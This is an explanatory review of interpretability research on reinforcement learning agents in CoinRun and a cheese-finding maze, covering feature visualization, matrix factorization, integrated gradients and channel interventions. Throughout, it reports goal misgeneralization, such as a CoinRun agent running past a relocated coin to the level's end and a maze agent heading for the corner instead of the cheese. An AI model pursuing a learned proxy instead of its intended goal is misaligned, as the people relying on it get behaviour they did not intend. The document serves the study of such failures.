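# Goal-relevant features inside maze-solving and CoinRun reinforcement learning agents

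## The games, the networks and the goals people ascribed to them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error, using a numerical reward to mark the outcomes its designers want. CoinRun and Maze are small video games that researchers use for this kind of training. In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that runs and jumps along an obstacle course to reach a coin. In Maze, it controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. Neural networks of modest size can master both games, and since 2020 researchers have examined several of these networks to look for internal features that represent the agent's goal.

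Watching an agent play is not enough to establish what goal it is pursuing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Anyone who had concluded from the training runs that the agent "wants the coin" would have labelled its behaviour without finding out what was driving it.

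### The two games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and the coin sits at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else, including progress toward it.

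At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, so the coin is off screen for much of a long level. Because a still image does not show motion, the original game also paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes Maze and a revised CoinRun. The revised game is considerably harder because it drops the speed squares. The CoinRun network that researchers analyzed in 2020 played the original version, while the agent that ran past the coin played the Procgen version.

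In Maze, the generator builds a maze of 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and pads the smaller ones with wall to fill a 25-by-25 grid. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent sees the whole maze, but in the same 64-by-64 format, so each square is only two or three pixels wide. Standard Procgen mazes can have the cheese anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues kept it in or near the top right corner during training.

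### How the agents learned

All of these agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO trains two functions together. The policy, or actor, takes the current image and gives a probability for each available action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, takes the same image and estimates the reward still to come.

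The critic's estimate of the reward still to come is discounted. The usual setting for these games multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent as much as one the agent is about to touch, and a coin 500 steps away for about 61 percent. Since CoinRun has only one reward, the critic's output amounts to a discounted probability that the agent will finish the level.

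Training alternates between playing and adjusting. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The gap is the action's advantage. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, while it also corrects the critic's predictions. The danger is an overlarge step based on one batch of luck. PPO therefore computes, for each action, the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, and maximizes the average of

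min( r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable, pushing it further brings no gain in that round.

According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), practitioners usually train the actor and critic with shared parameters when the input is an image, because what one learns about the images can help the other. In the agents here, the actor and critic also share most of the network and separate only near the end. This complicates the search for goals because the critic only guides training, and deleting its output from a finished agent does not change how the agent plays. A feature in the shared layers that raises the value estimate when a coin appears may therefore have no effect on where the character runs.

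### Inside the networks

The shared part of each network consists mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over its input. Each filter computes a number, called an activation, at every position, and this number is high where the patch under the filter matches the filter's pattern. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. A channel keeps the spatial arrangement of the screen, so a high activation in its upper left part usually reflects something in the upper left of the image. Each filter in the next layer draws on all of these channels. Pooling steps between layers merge neighbouring activations, which makes the grids smaller and coarser.

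The filters consist of weights, which stay fixed after training. The network computes new activations for each image. An experimenter can edit either. Changing a weight alters the agent permanently, while changing an activation affects only one pass through the network, so the experimenter has to repeat the change at every step to maintain the effect.

The CoinRun network of the 2020 study is small. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the rest with 32 each, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The last dense layer has ten outputs, one for the value estimate and nine for the actions (six ways of moving or jumping and three that do nothing). The network is a simplified version of a deeper standard design called IMPALA, changed to make it easier for people to interpret. Among other changes, it leaves out the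 residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back afterwards. Without them, all information has to pass through every layer. The network has no memory and chooses each action from one image. It was trained for about two billion time steps.

The maze network keeps the residual connections. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, in three blocks of five. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers, each corresponding to a patch of maze roughly one and a half squares wide. Langosco and colleagues had trained it as one of 15 networks, numbered *n* = 1 to 15. They trained each on 100,000 mazes with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Most of the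 later work concerns the network with *n* = 5. Mini and colleagues chose it because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, and because it is large enough to be hard to understand.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin used a different network, a residual one based on the IMPALA architecture, so the 2020 study's findings about its own five-layer network may not apply to that agent.

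### Intended goals, goal labels and proxies

An agent's intended goal is the outcome it was rewarded for, which is touching the coin in CoinRun and reaching the cheese in the maze. A goal label is an investigator's description of the agent's observed behavior, such as "get the coin" or "go to the corner". Both can be identified without looking inside the network, so neither establishes what the network encodes. What it encodes could match the intended goal, match different labels in different levels, or have no short name in English.

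Langosco and colleagues offered their descriptions of the agents' goals as hypotheses ("navigating to the right-hand end of the level" for CoinRun, the upper right corner for Maze) and noted that other goals could fit the same behaviour. A CoinRun agent might, for instance, be heading for a tall, left-facing wall, since one stands at the end of every level.

The intended goal in CoinRun is the coin, and the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for it because the two are in the same place during training but can be in different places later. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent after such a change but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent guidance. "Right" has both advantages over the coin, since the agent can follow that direction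 from the first step, before any coin comes into view.

Why can't training behaviour show which of the two an agent has learned? The formal treatment by Langosco and colleagues includes a rule for inferring goals from play, which is ordinary Bayesian reasoning: a goal's probability, given the play, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would have played that way. Dividing the result for one goal by the result for another gives

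P(coin | play) / P(right | play) = [ P(play | coin) / P(play | right) ] × [ P(coin) / P(right) ]

On the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand end make practically the same moves. The first fraction on the right-hand side of the equation is then 1, so watching the agent play leaves the observer's odds unchanged, no matter how many episodes they watch.

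The training reward does not distinguish between the two agents either, because both collect the same amount. Which one training produces depends on which solution is easier for the network to learn with the algorithm used. Testing on new levels, the standard check on a trained agent, does not help either. Cobbe and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels solved 99 percent of those and about 67 percent of unseen ones, whereas agents with an unlimited supply of training levels solved about 98 percent of unseen ones. That is good evidence that the second group had learned to play rather than memorized routes, but because every unseen level also had its coin at the far right, it does not show whether they had learned to pursue the coin or to move right.

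Situations in which the goals call for different moves help to tell them apart. Some ambiguities remain even then, because an agent that values the coin at 10 and one that values it at 20 will behave alike everywhere. Moving the coin can resolve the ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end. The maze network with *n* = 5 is a less clear-cut case. With *n* = 1 the cheese and the corner coincide exactly, but with *n* = 5 the cheese can lie anywhere in a 5-by-5 region and may be down a side passage, so an agent that could only navigate to the corner would have missed some rewards. Training therefore put some pressure on the network to locate the cheese, and it would not be very surprising to find both goals in it.

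A failing agent may not be pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues therefore propose to call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed tables of reactions to what lies directly ahead. They could compute this in a simple grid world. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, while one that had only memorized a route and got lost had a probability of 0.07. The computation is intractable for games like CoinRun, so people still have to watch the agent and judge whether it looks purposeful.

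### What can be read out and what the network uses

Examining the network's internals can also mislead, even though it seems to avoid these problems. If a channel is active whenever a coin is on the screen, an investigator can read the coin's presence from the network, but this alone means little. The coin is in the input image, so traces of it will appear in many places whether or not any later computation uses them. In training levels, the coin and the end wall also appear together, so a channel that responds to the wall will correlate with the coin.

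Testing whether the network uses a piece of information requires changing only that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a blog post about the same *n* = 5 maze network, gives a small example. It compares mazes that differ in a single wall and picks out channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. The channel's activations summed to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up and to less than 11 when it led elsewhere. In mazes like those used in training, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, so "the cheese is up" looked like a fair description of the channel.

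The description "the cheese is up" failed when the cheese was outside its usual region. The author selected large mazes where the mouse was at the fork between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner, and the channel's sum was above 30. The mouse still went up in about 95 percent of them, and usually missed the cheese. This suggests that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but some other part of the network could have caused both the high sum and the move. To test this, the author set the whole channel to zero and ran 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. The share of mazes in which it found the cheese rose from 40 to 52 percent. The network therefore does use channel 121, and "go up" describes the channel's effect better than "the cheese is up".

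Interventions can mislead too. Zero is a common value for channel 121, but another channel in the same layer never drops below about 20, so setting that one to zero puts the network in a state that no real maze produces. Mini and colleagues used a gentler method called resampling, which replaces activations with those the network computes for a different maze, so the inserted values are at least ones the network produces by itself. Interventions that leave behavior unchanged are harder to interpret. In the blog post's experiment, zeroing 16 seemingly important channels at once shifted the action probabilities a good deal, yet the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, presumably because other channels carried enough of the same information.

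## How object features were found in a CoinRun agent

Before experimenters can switch off a coin feature, they have to find a channel, or a combination of channels, that responds to coins. The researchers who studied the five-layer CoinRun network in 2020 first tried a method that had produced striking pictures from image classifiers, but it gave them nothing usable. They then found features with a cruder method, collecting the pieces of screen that activated the network most strongly.

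### Images made from noise

*Feature Visualization* (2017) explains the method they tried first, gradient-based feature visualization. The experimenter picks one activation in a trained network and feeds in an image of random noise. Calculus gives the gradient, which states for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. The experimenter then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

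new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

The network stays fixed while the image changes. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the finished images include patches of dog fur and several kinds of ball.

This method is attractive for finding goals because it can separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. Most screens that activate a detector for the end wall will also contain a coin, but an image made from noise to activate that detector need not include one.

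Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but doesn't look like a real picture. To prevent this, researchers blur the image between steps, for example, or jitter it by a few pixels so that only patterns that survive small shifts remain.

With the CoinRun network the method gave featureless clouds of colour, even with jitter. Only the first layer, whose filters act directly on the pixels, yielded pictures comparable to those from a photograph classifier. The researchers then tried a number of remedies:

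- They made the jitter stronger and weaker. Rotating and rescaling the image, which help with photographs, suited CoinRun less well because its screens always have the same orientation and scale.
- The clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure magenta or cyan. A penalty shrank the extreme patches but did not otherwise help.
- They changed the target. Instead of exciting one neuron, they tried to exaggerate the whole pattern of activations that a real screen produces, or to excite combinations of channels.
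- They retrained the network on a version of the game with procedurally generated artwork, added random noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images that someone has altered to mislead it.

None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

The researchers believe this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, so a network can identify an object from a small configuration of pixels. These shortcuts work on the game's own screens, but gradient steps move through the space of all possible images, most of which look nothing like CoinRun, and there the shortcuts give unpredictable results. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. The closest they came was the new artwork, and when that failed to help, they suggested that even the modified game still allowed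 shortcuts.

Similar problems had already appeared with Atari agents. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but still got images far from any state of the game. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) optimized images for agents that played the submarine game Seaquest. An image for one output of an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm seemed to show submarines and the seabed, but images for an agent trained with the older DQN algorithm were not interpretable in this way.

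### Patches from the agent's own play

The method that worked on CoinRun uses only real game screens. Earlier, Such and colleagues had applied a simple version to Atari agents. They ran the agent, recorded one filter's activations, and cut out the piece of screen that produced each of the highest ones. This confirmed that a neuron in one Seaquest agent responded most strongly to submarines. The CoinRun researchers added a step that looks for combinations of channels.

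They saved a few thousand screens, spaced well apart in the agent's play, and recorded the activations each one produced in layer 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers. They arranged these in a matrix with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels, so a row lists how strongly the channels respond to one small patch. One pooling step before this layer halves the width and height of the 64-by-64 image, which leaves roughly 1,000 positions per screen, so two thousand screens would give about two million rows. The matrix does not record where on the screen a patch was, and shuffling the rows would not affect the factorization.

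Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates this matrix V as a product of two smaller ones:

V ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a direction, meaning a set of weights on the channels. Each row of W gives the amount of each direction in one patch. The algorithm adjusts W and H to make the squared error small while keeping every entry at zero or above. Here is a made-up case with four patches, three channels and two directions, where direction 1 is (2, 1, 0) and direction 2 is (0, 1, 3):

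| Patch | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Amount of direction 1 | Amount of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Patch 3, for instance, is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The fit is exact here but only approximate with real activations. Channel B is active in every patch and would be hard to name by itself, but the two directions sort the patches neatly. The algorithm only groups the channels, so a person has to name the directions by looking at the images. If patch 1 shows a coin and patch 4 a buzzsaw, an investigator can label the directions "coin" and "buzzsaw".

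*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) had earlier applied NMF to GoogLeNet. Networks of this type replace negative activations with zero, so a method restricted to non-negative numbers suits them. The restriction makes the approximation less efficient, but the resulting groups seemed more independent and more meaningful. That work computed new groups for every image, whereas the CoinRun researchers factorized thousands of screens together so that one coin direction could be used for the whole game. Their directions were close to single channels, so the factorization mostly picked out the most relevant of the 32 channels. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) later found features in language models with a relaxed form of NMF that allows some negative numbers.

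Finally, for each direction, the researchers displayed the patches with the strongest activation side by side, limiting how many could come from the same screen position.

Giving up synthetic images may not have mattered much. In an experiment on an image classifier, people judged which of two squares, each covering part of an image, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60 percent of the time without any visualization, 68 percent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent with other aids such as real examples.

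### The sixteen labels

The researchers published patches for 16 directions in layer 2b, which they labeled by hand. Most of the labels describe scenery: left and right ends of platforms, a step, the left edge and top left corner of a box, and short and long left-facing walls. One direction is labeled "coin" and another "buzzsaw obstacle".

The coin is the intended goal, and the long left-facing wall at the end of the level is a possible proxy for it. Layer 2b carries information about both, so finding a coin feature there does not show which of the two guides the agent.

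Several labels combine more than one thing. One direction responds to "velocity info or left edge of screen", another to "agent or enemy moving right", and a third to "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The researchers ended one label, "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?", with a question mark.

Even the direction labeled "coin" responds to more than coins. Because the character and the speed squares never move on the screen, a channel can respond to unrelated things at different positions. To check for this, the researchers looked for the screen that most excited the direction at each position. On the right side, the coin direction responded to coins. Across most of the left half it hardly responded, because coins never appear there. But in the top left corner it responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which happens when the character is moving right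 at full speed.

The same direction is therefore active for a coin ahead and for fast movement to the right. Later layers can use position to distinguish the two, because the speed square never moves. But deleting the direction everywhere removes some information about speed as well as the information about coins, so any change in behaviour could come from either loss.

### How extreme examples flatter a label

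Showing only the strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. Suppose a direction's activation is 5 when the screen contains a platform and 6 when it also contains a buzzsaw. Among thousands of screens, enough will have both objects to fill the display, so an investigator will see a buzzsaw in every picture, even though the platform accounts for five sixths of the activation.

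Something like this seems to have happened with the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction. All of its displayed patches contain buzzsaws, but during play it is often active on platforms without them. Similarly, a coin direction could respond mainly to something at the end of the level and only slightly to the coin, yet still have coins in most of its top examples.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines a neuron in the language model BERT. In one collection of text, the examples that activated the neuron most strongly seemed to concern song titles. The strongest examples from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. The paper therefore recommends using several datasets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise warns that a biased dataset can produce misleading explanations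 even when all the examples are real. The CoinRun patches all came from the agent's own play on levels with the coin at the far right, so they cannot show how the coin direction responds to a coin anywhere else.

People are also good at seeing patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control from the BERT work in which annotators looked at the top examples for individual neurons and for random combinations of neurons. They found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 82 percent of the sets for random combinations, compared with 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences. So a convincing description was no evidence that a neuron was special. This may be less of a problem in image networks. According to *Feature Visualization*, random directions in GoogLeNet often look interpretable, but less often than single channels do. The 16 CoinRun labels would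 be more convincing with a similar comparison.

### Training levels and the diversity hypothesis

Much the same procedure mostly failed on other CoinRun agents, which is somewhat reassuring. When the researchers trained a network on only 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that it had memorized how many steps remained.

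The researchers had already noticed that clear features were hard to find outside layer 2b, which deals with objects and their positions. The level generator randomizes the arrangement of objects, while the artwork and the rules of the game hardly vary. Earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour configurations, and later ones of mixtures that were hard to decipher.

From this they drew the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops features that people can interpret at a given level, such as the level of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They argued for the "only if" half on the grounds that a network that sees little variety can succeed by memorizing, and nothing in its training favours features that work generally. They meant the "if" half more loosely, because variety alone does not make a feature useful for the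 task.

CoinRun is well suited to testing this idea because experimenters can set the exact number of training levels, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. The researchers trained two networks for each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They extracted eight features from each network using a variant of NMF that accounts for how much activations contribute to the value estimate. Two researchers independently scored how consistently each feature picked out the same objects and whether its contribution to the value estimate made sense. The table gives the results as percentages, with the two networks side by side.

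| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features interpretable, researcher 1 | Features interpretable, researcher 2 | Mean of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62, 64 | 53, 15 | 9, 4 | 20 |
| 300 | 67, 68 | 23, 14 | 9, 6 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 75, 73 | 11, 15 | 10, 21 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90, 90 | 45, 24 | 26, 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 98, 97 | 90, 54 | 56, 73 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99, 99 | 75, 90 | 90, 84 | 85 |
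| 100,000 | 99, 99 | 91, 96 | 70, 78 | 84 |

Every one of these networks completed more than 99 percent of its training levels, so training success doesn't indicate whether a network's features are interpretable. As the number of training levels increases from 1,000 to 10,000, interpretability and success on unseen levels both increase. Below 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rises by about 11 points as levels are added, but interpretability scores stay low and, if anything, fall.

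The scores are unreliable. One researcher gave the network trained on 100 levels a score of 53 percent, while the other gave it 9 percent. Neither was told the number of training levels, but both could guess, because a smooth value curve indicates that a network has memorized its levels. They also found the scoring tedious and stopped once the trend looked clear, which introduces selection bias. The researchers called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

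The design of the network also matters. The researchers simplified the standard architecture, and cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to make the most difference, because it concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. Diverse training levels might not have produced such a tidy set of labels in a deeper network.

At every training set size, the levels varied in the arrangement of obstacles and platforms but not in the relation between the coin and its proxies. If the hypothesis is right, training on 100,000 such levels could produce a clear coin detector without teaching the network to aim for the coin rather than the end of the level.

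### Visualization through a learned simulator

Rupprecht and colleagues kept the gradient steps but avoided the clouds of colour by training a second network, a generator, on 10,000 screens from an Atari agent's play. The generator turned a list of 100 numbers into a plausible game screen. They took gradient steps on those numbers instead of the pixels, which kept the results looking like the game.

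Researchers generated screens that would make a Seaquest agent favour each action in turn. For every action, many of the screens showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, although only going up can save it at that point. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

A generator can also leave out details the agent needs. In Pong, an agent's score fell from 14 on real screens to −8 on an ordinary generator's copies of them, because the generator left out the ball, which is so small that omitting it hardly affects the training error. Rupprecht and colleagues restored the score to 14 by giving extra weight to the pixels that most influenced the agent and by training the generator to preserve the agent's outputs. More generally, *Feature Visualization* points out that one may not know whether something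 in the picture comes from the network under study or from the generator.

*Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues that Lee Sharkey presented, extends the idea from single screens to sequences of CoinRun play. Their agent, unlike the one in the 2020 study, has a memory, so a single image cannot show everything that leads to an action. They trained a network to simulate the game and placed the trained agent inside it, so that gradients could pass backwards through both over many time steps. By adjusting the numbers that start a simulation, they produced sequences in which the agent's value estimate was high, low, rising or falling, and others in which the agent took chosen actions or one of its hidden neurons was especially active.

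*Saliency as causality*, the write-up, is an unfinished draft with limited results. It reports that most of the agent's hidden neurons were hard to interpret. Combinations of neurons looked more meaningful, but the draft has the placeholder "XYZ" where it should name what they correspond to. In a promising test, the experimenters moved the agent's internal state in the direction associated with boxes, on which the character can safely land, whenever it moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft marks the figures that would show how much more often as still to be done.

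The simulator also had limits. The team turned off the background images to make the game easier to simulate, and the simulations followed only the agent's most probable action at each step. Some simulated episodes continued after the character reached the coin, which would have ended the real game.

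## What the CoinRun value estimate depends on, and tests by editing weights

The coin direction in layer 2b responds to coins, but later layers might not use it. Researchers studying the five-layer CoinRun network therefore measured how much each activation in that layer contributes to the critic's output, which estimates the discounted probability that the agent will finish the level. They also edited the network's weights to see whether removing a feature changed how the agent played.

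### Dividing the estimate among activations

Let A(x) be the activations that layer 2b produces for a screen x, and let F be the function the rest of the network applies to them to get the value estimate, V(x) = F(A(x)). One simple way to score an activation is to multiply it by the gradient of F with respect to that activation, which measures how sensitive the value estimate is to it.

This score fails when the output levels off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5a), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as a goes from 0 to 1. The curve is almost flat at a = 1, so the gradient times the activation is only 0.034 there. This makes the activation look nearly irrelevant even though it produced the whole output.

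Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by averaging the sensitivity over the whole rise. The CoinRun researchers applied it to layer 2b. They scaled all the layer's activations together from zero to their observed values a = A(x), which is a straight path, and calculated for each activation

contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ at αa) dα

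where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example above, this gives 0.993, the full change in the output.

The contributions always add up to the change in the output. A small step dα along the path changes each activation by aᵢ dα, and so changes the output by the sum of aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ × dα over all activations. Adding up the steps from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F:

sum of all contributions = F(A(x)) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

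F(0) is the value estimate when every activation in the layer is zero. In this network it was of the same order as the average estimate, so a positive contribution can be read as "good news" for the agent's prospects and a negative one as "bad news". The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, so the sum is approximate too. For the steep curve above, ten points would give 0.77 instead of 0.993, though the CoinRun critic may not curve so sharply.

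The results depend on the starting point. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which starting from zero and starting from the average input gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

They also depend on the path. Suppose an output is the product of two activations, both of which end at 1. On the straight path, each gets half the credit. If the first activation reaches 1 before the second starts to rise, the second gets all the credit, because the product stays at zero until then. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path on the grounds that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

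Another natural path for hidden layers starts from the input image. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gradually changes a baseline image into the real one and tracks the hidden activations. Every point on this path comes from some image, even if it is a faded one, whereas there may be no screen that produces the half-strength activations on the CoinRun researchers' path.

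### Directions that matter to the critic

The researchers then applied NMF to the contributions instead of the activations. Contributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so they put the positive parts and the sizes of the negative parts in separate rows of the matrix.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a platform channel has an activation of 10 and each unit adds 0.001 to the value estimate, while a coin channel has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.02. The platform channel then contributes 0.01 and the coin channel 0.04. NMF is fitted to keep the squared error small, so when it has only a few directions, they mostly capture the largest entries. It would therefore favour the platform channel if applied to activations, and the coin channel if applied to contributions.

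The real network behaved much like this. The first four directions from activations had labels such as "short left-facing wall" and "left end of platform". When the researchers instead reduced the contributions to four directions, they labelled them "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". One would expect these features to affect the agent's chances.

The contributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. They were concentrated in a few places. On one screen that the researchers chose as an illustration, ten combinations of position and direction made up more than 80 percent of the total absolute contribution.

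### Objects that were not there

To find mistakes in the network, the researchers looked for steps with unusually large positive or negative advantages. In two cases, which they called "hallucinations", the value estimate jumped for a single step because the network responded to something that was not on the screen.

In the first case, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The attribution indicated that the network had detected the shape as a coin. In the second case, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent when the grey-blue character crouched against a mottled background and the network detected it as a buzzsaw. Neither change lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

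The estimate discounts reward by 0.999 per step, so the sizes of the jumps help explain them. If the agent were certain to succeed, an estimate of 95 percent would mean the coin was about 51 steps away, and 98 percent about 20. The first jump is therefore roughly what we would expect if the coin suddenly seemed closer. The second would correspond to a delay of about 100 steps, which makes little sense for a buzzsaw, so it more likely reflects a lower estimated chance of survival.

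The first case also shows that the critic's estimate can rise when something merely looks like a coin. But it is weak evidence about what the coin contributes by itself, because the shape was beside a wall. The second case is harder to interpret in detail because most of the directions had sizeable positive and negative contributions on that screen. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

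### The coin and the wall

Some contributions had the wrong sign on ordinary screens too. In one example, the buzzsaw direction contributed positively at one position and negatively right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that collinearity caused this. When two things nearly always appear together, training constrains their combined effect on the estimate but not how the network divides that effect between them.

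They illustrated this with the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As long as the coin and wall appear together, any pair of numbers that adds up to 2 gives the same predicted value and the same training error, including 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall.

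The versions differ when the coin and the wall appear separately. The table adds a third version, in which the estimate rises by 2 points only if both are present. The increase is 2 × coin × wall, where coin and wall are each 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| How the critic combines them | Contributions when both are visible (coin, wall) | Estimate with both | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
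| 1 for the coin plus 1 for the wall | 1, 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin minus 1 for the wall | 3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 only if both are present | 1, 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

If the critic added separate amounts for the coin and the wall, integrated gradients would recover those amounts, and an investigator could work out the estimate when the two are apart. But the first and third versions have identical contributions on training levels, even though a coin by itself raises the estimate in only one of them. The real network has several layers after 2b that could make the coin's effect depend on the wall, so a positive contribution from the coin on training levels cannot establish that the critic values a coin without the wall.

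*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the change in output, and linear if features that act separately get the contributions they would get alone. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, two models can have the same attributions at an input and yet respond in completely different ways when the input changes. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than guessing how the model will respond. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the CoinRun attributions are wrong, but it means they need separate confirmation.

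A negative contribution from the wall channel would not necessarily mean that walls predict less reward. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one input equals the quantity to be predicted minus some unrelated noise, and a second input is that same noise. The best model adds the two inputs to cancel the noise, so integrated gradients gives the noise input a contribution even though it carries no information about the answer. The wall channel could similarly correct for an unwanted part of the coin channel's response, although nobody has shown that it does. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model's behaviour requires knowing which features were correlated in its training data.

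### Changing one thing at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. For the coin and the wall this would take four versions of each screen: with both, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with neither. The quantity

V(both) − V(coin alone) − V(wall alone) + V(neither)

is 0 for the first two versions in the table and 2 for the third. The individual differences then show how much the coin adds with and without the wall.

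Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, ran a test of this form on another PPO critic. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent must make an iron pickaxe before it can collect a diamond. They took saved game states, added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe, and changed nothing else. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe on the spot, since a diamond would be useful there even without a pickaxe. In 95.61 percent of the remaining states, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe.

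They concluded that the critic had learned when a diamond can be collected. The ranking alone does not quite establish this, because a critic that added one amount for any diamond and another for any pickaxe would also rank the version with both highest. Another of their experiments makes that explanation less likely. When they gave the agent an inventory from late in the game, the value estimate fell in both early and late scenes for 89.1 percent of the pairs they tested, apparently because a full inventory means the agent has already collected most of the available rewards. If an extra tool usually lowers the estimate, a critic that just added the two amounts would not rank the version with both highest.

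The CoinRun researchers did not report a comparable test with the coin and the wall. Langosco and colleagues later examined value estimates on levels where they had moved the coin.

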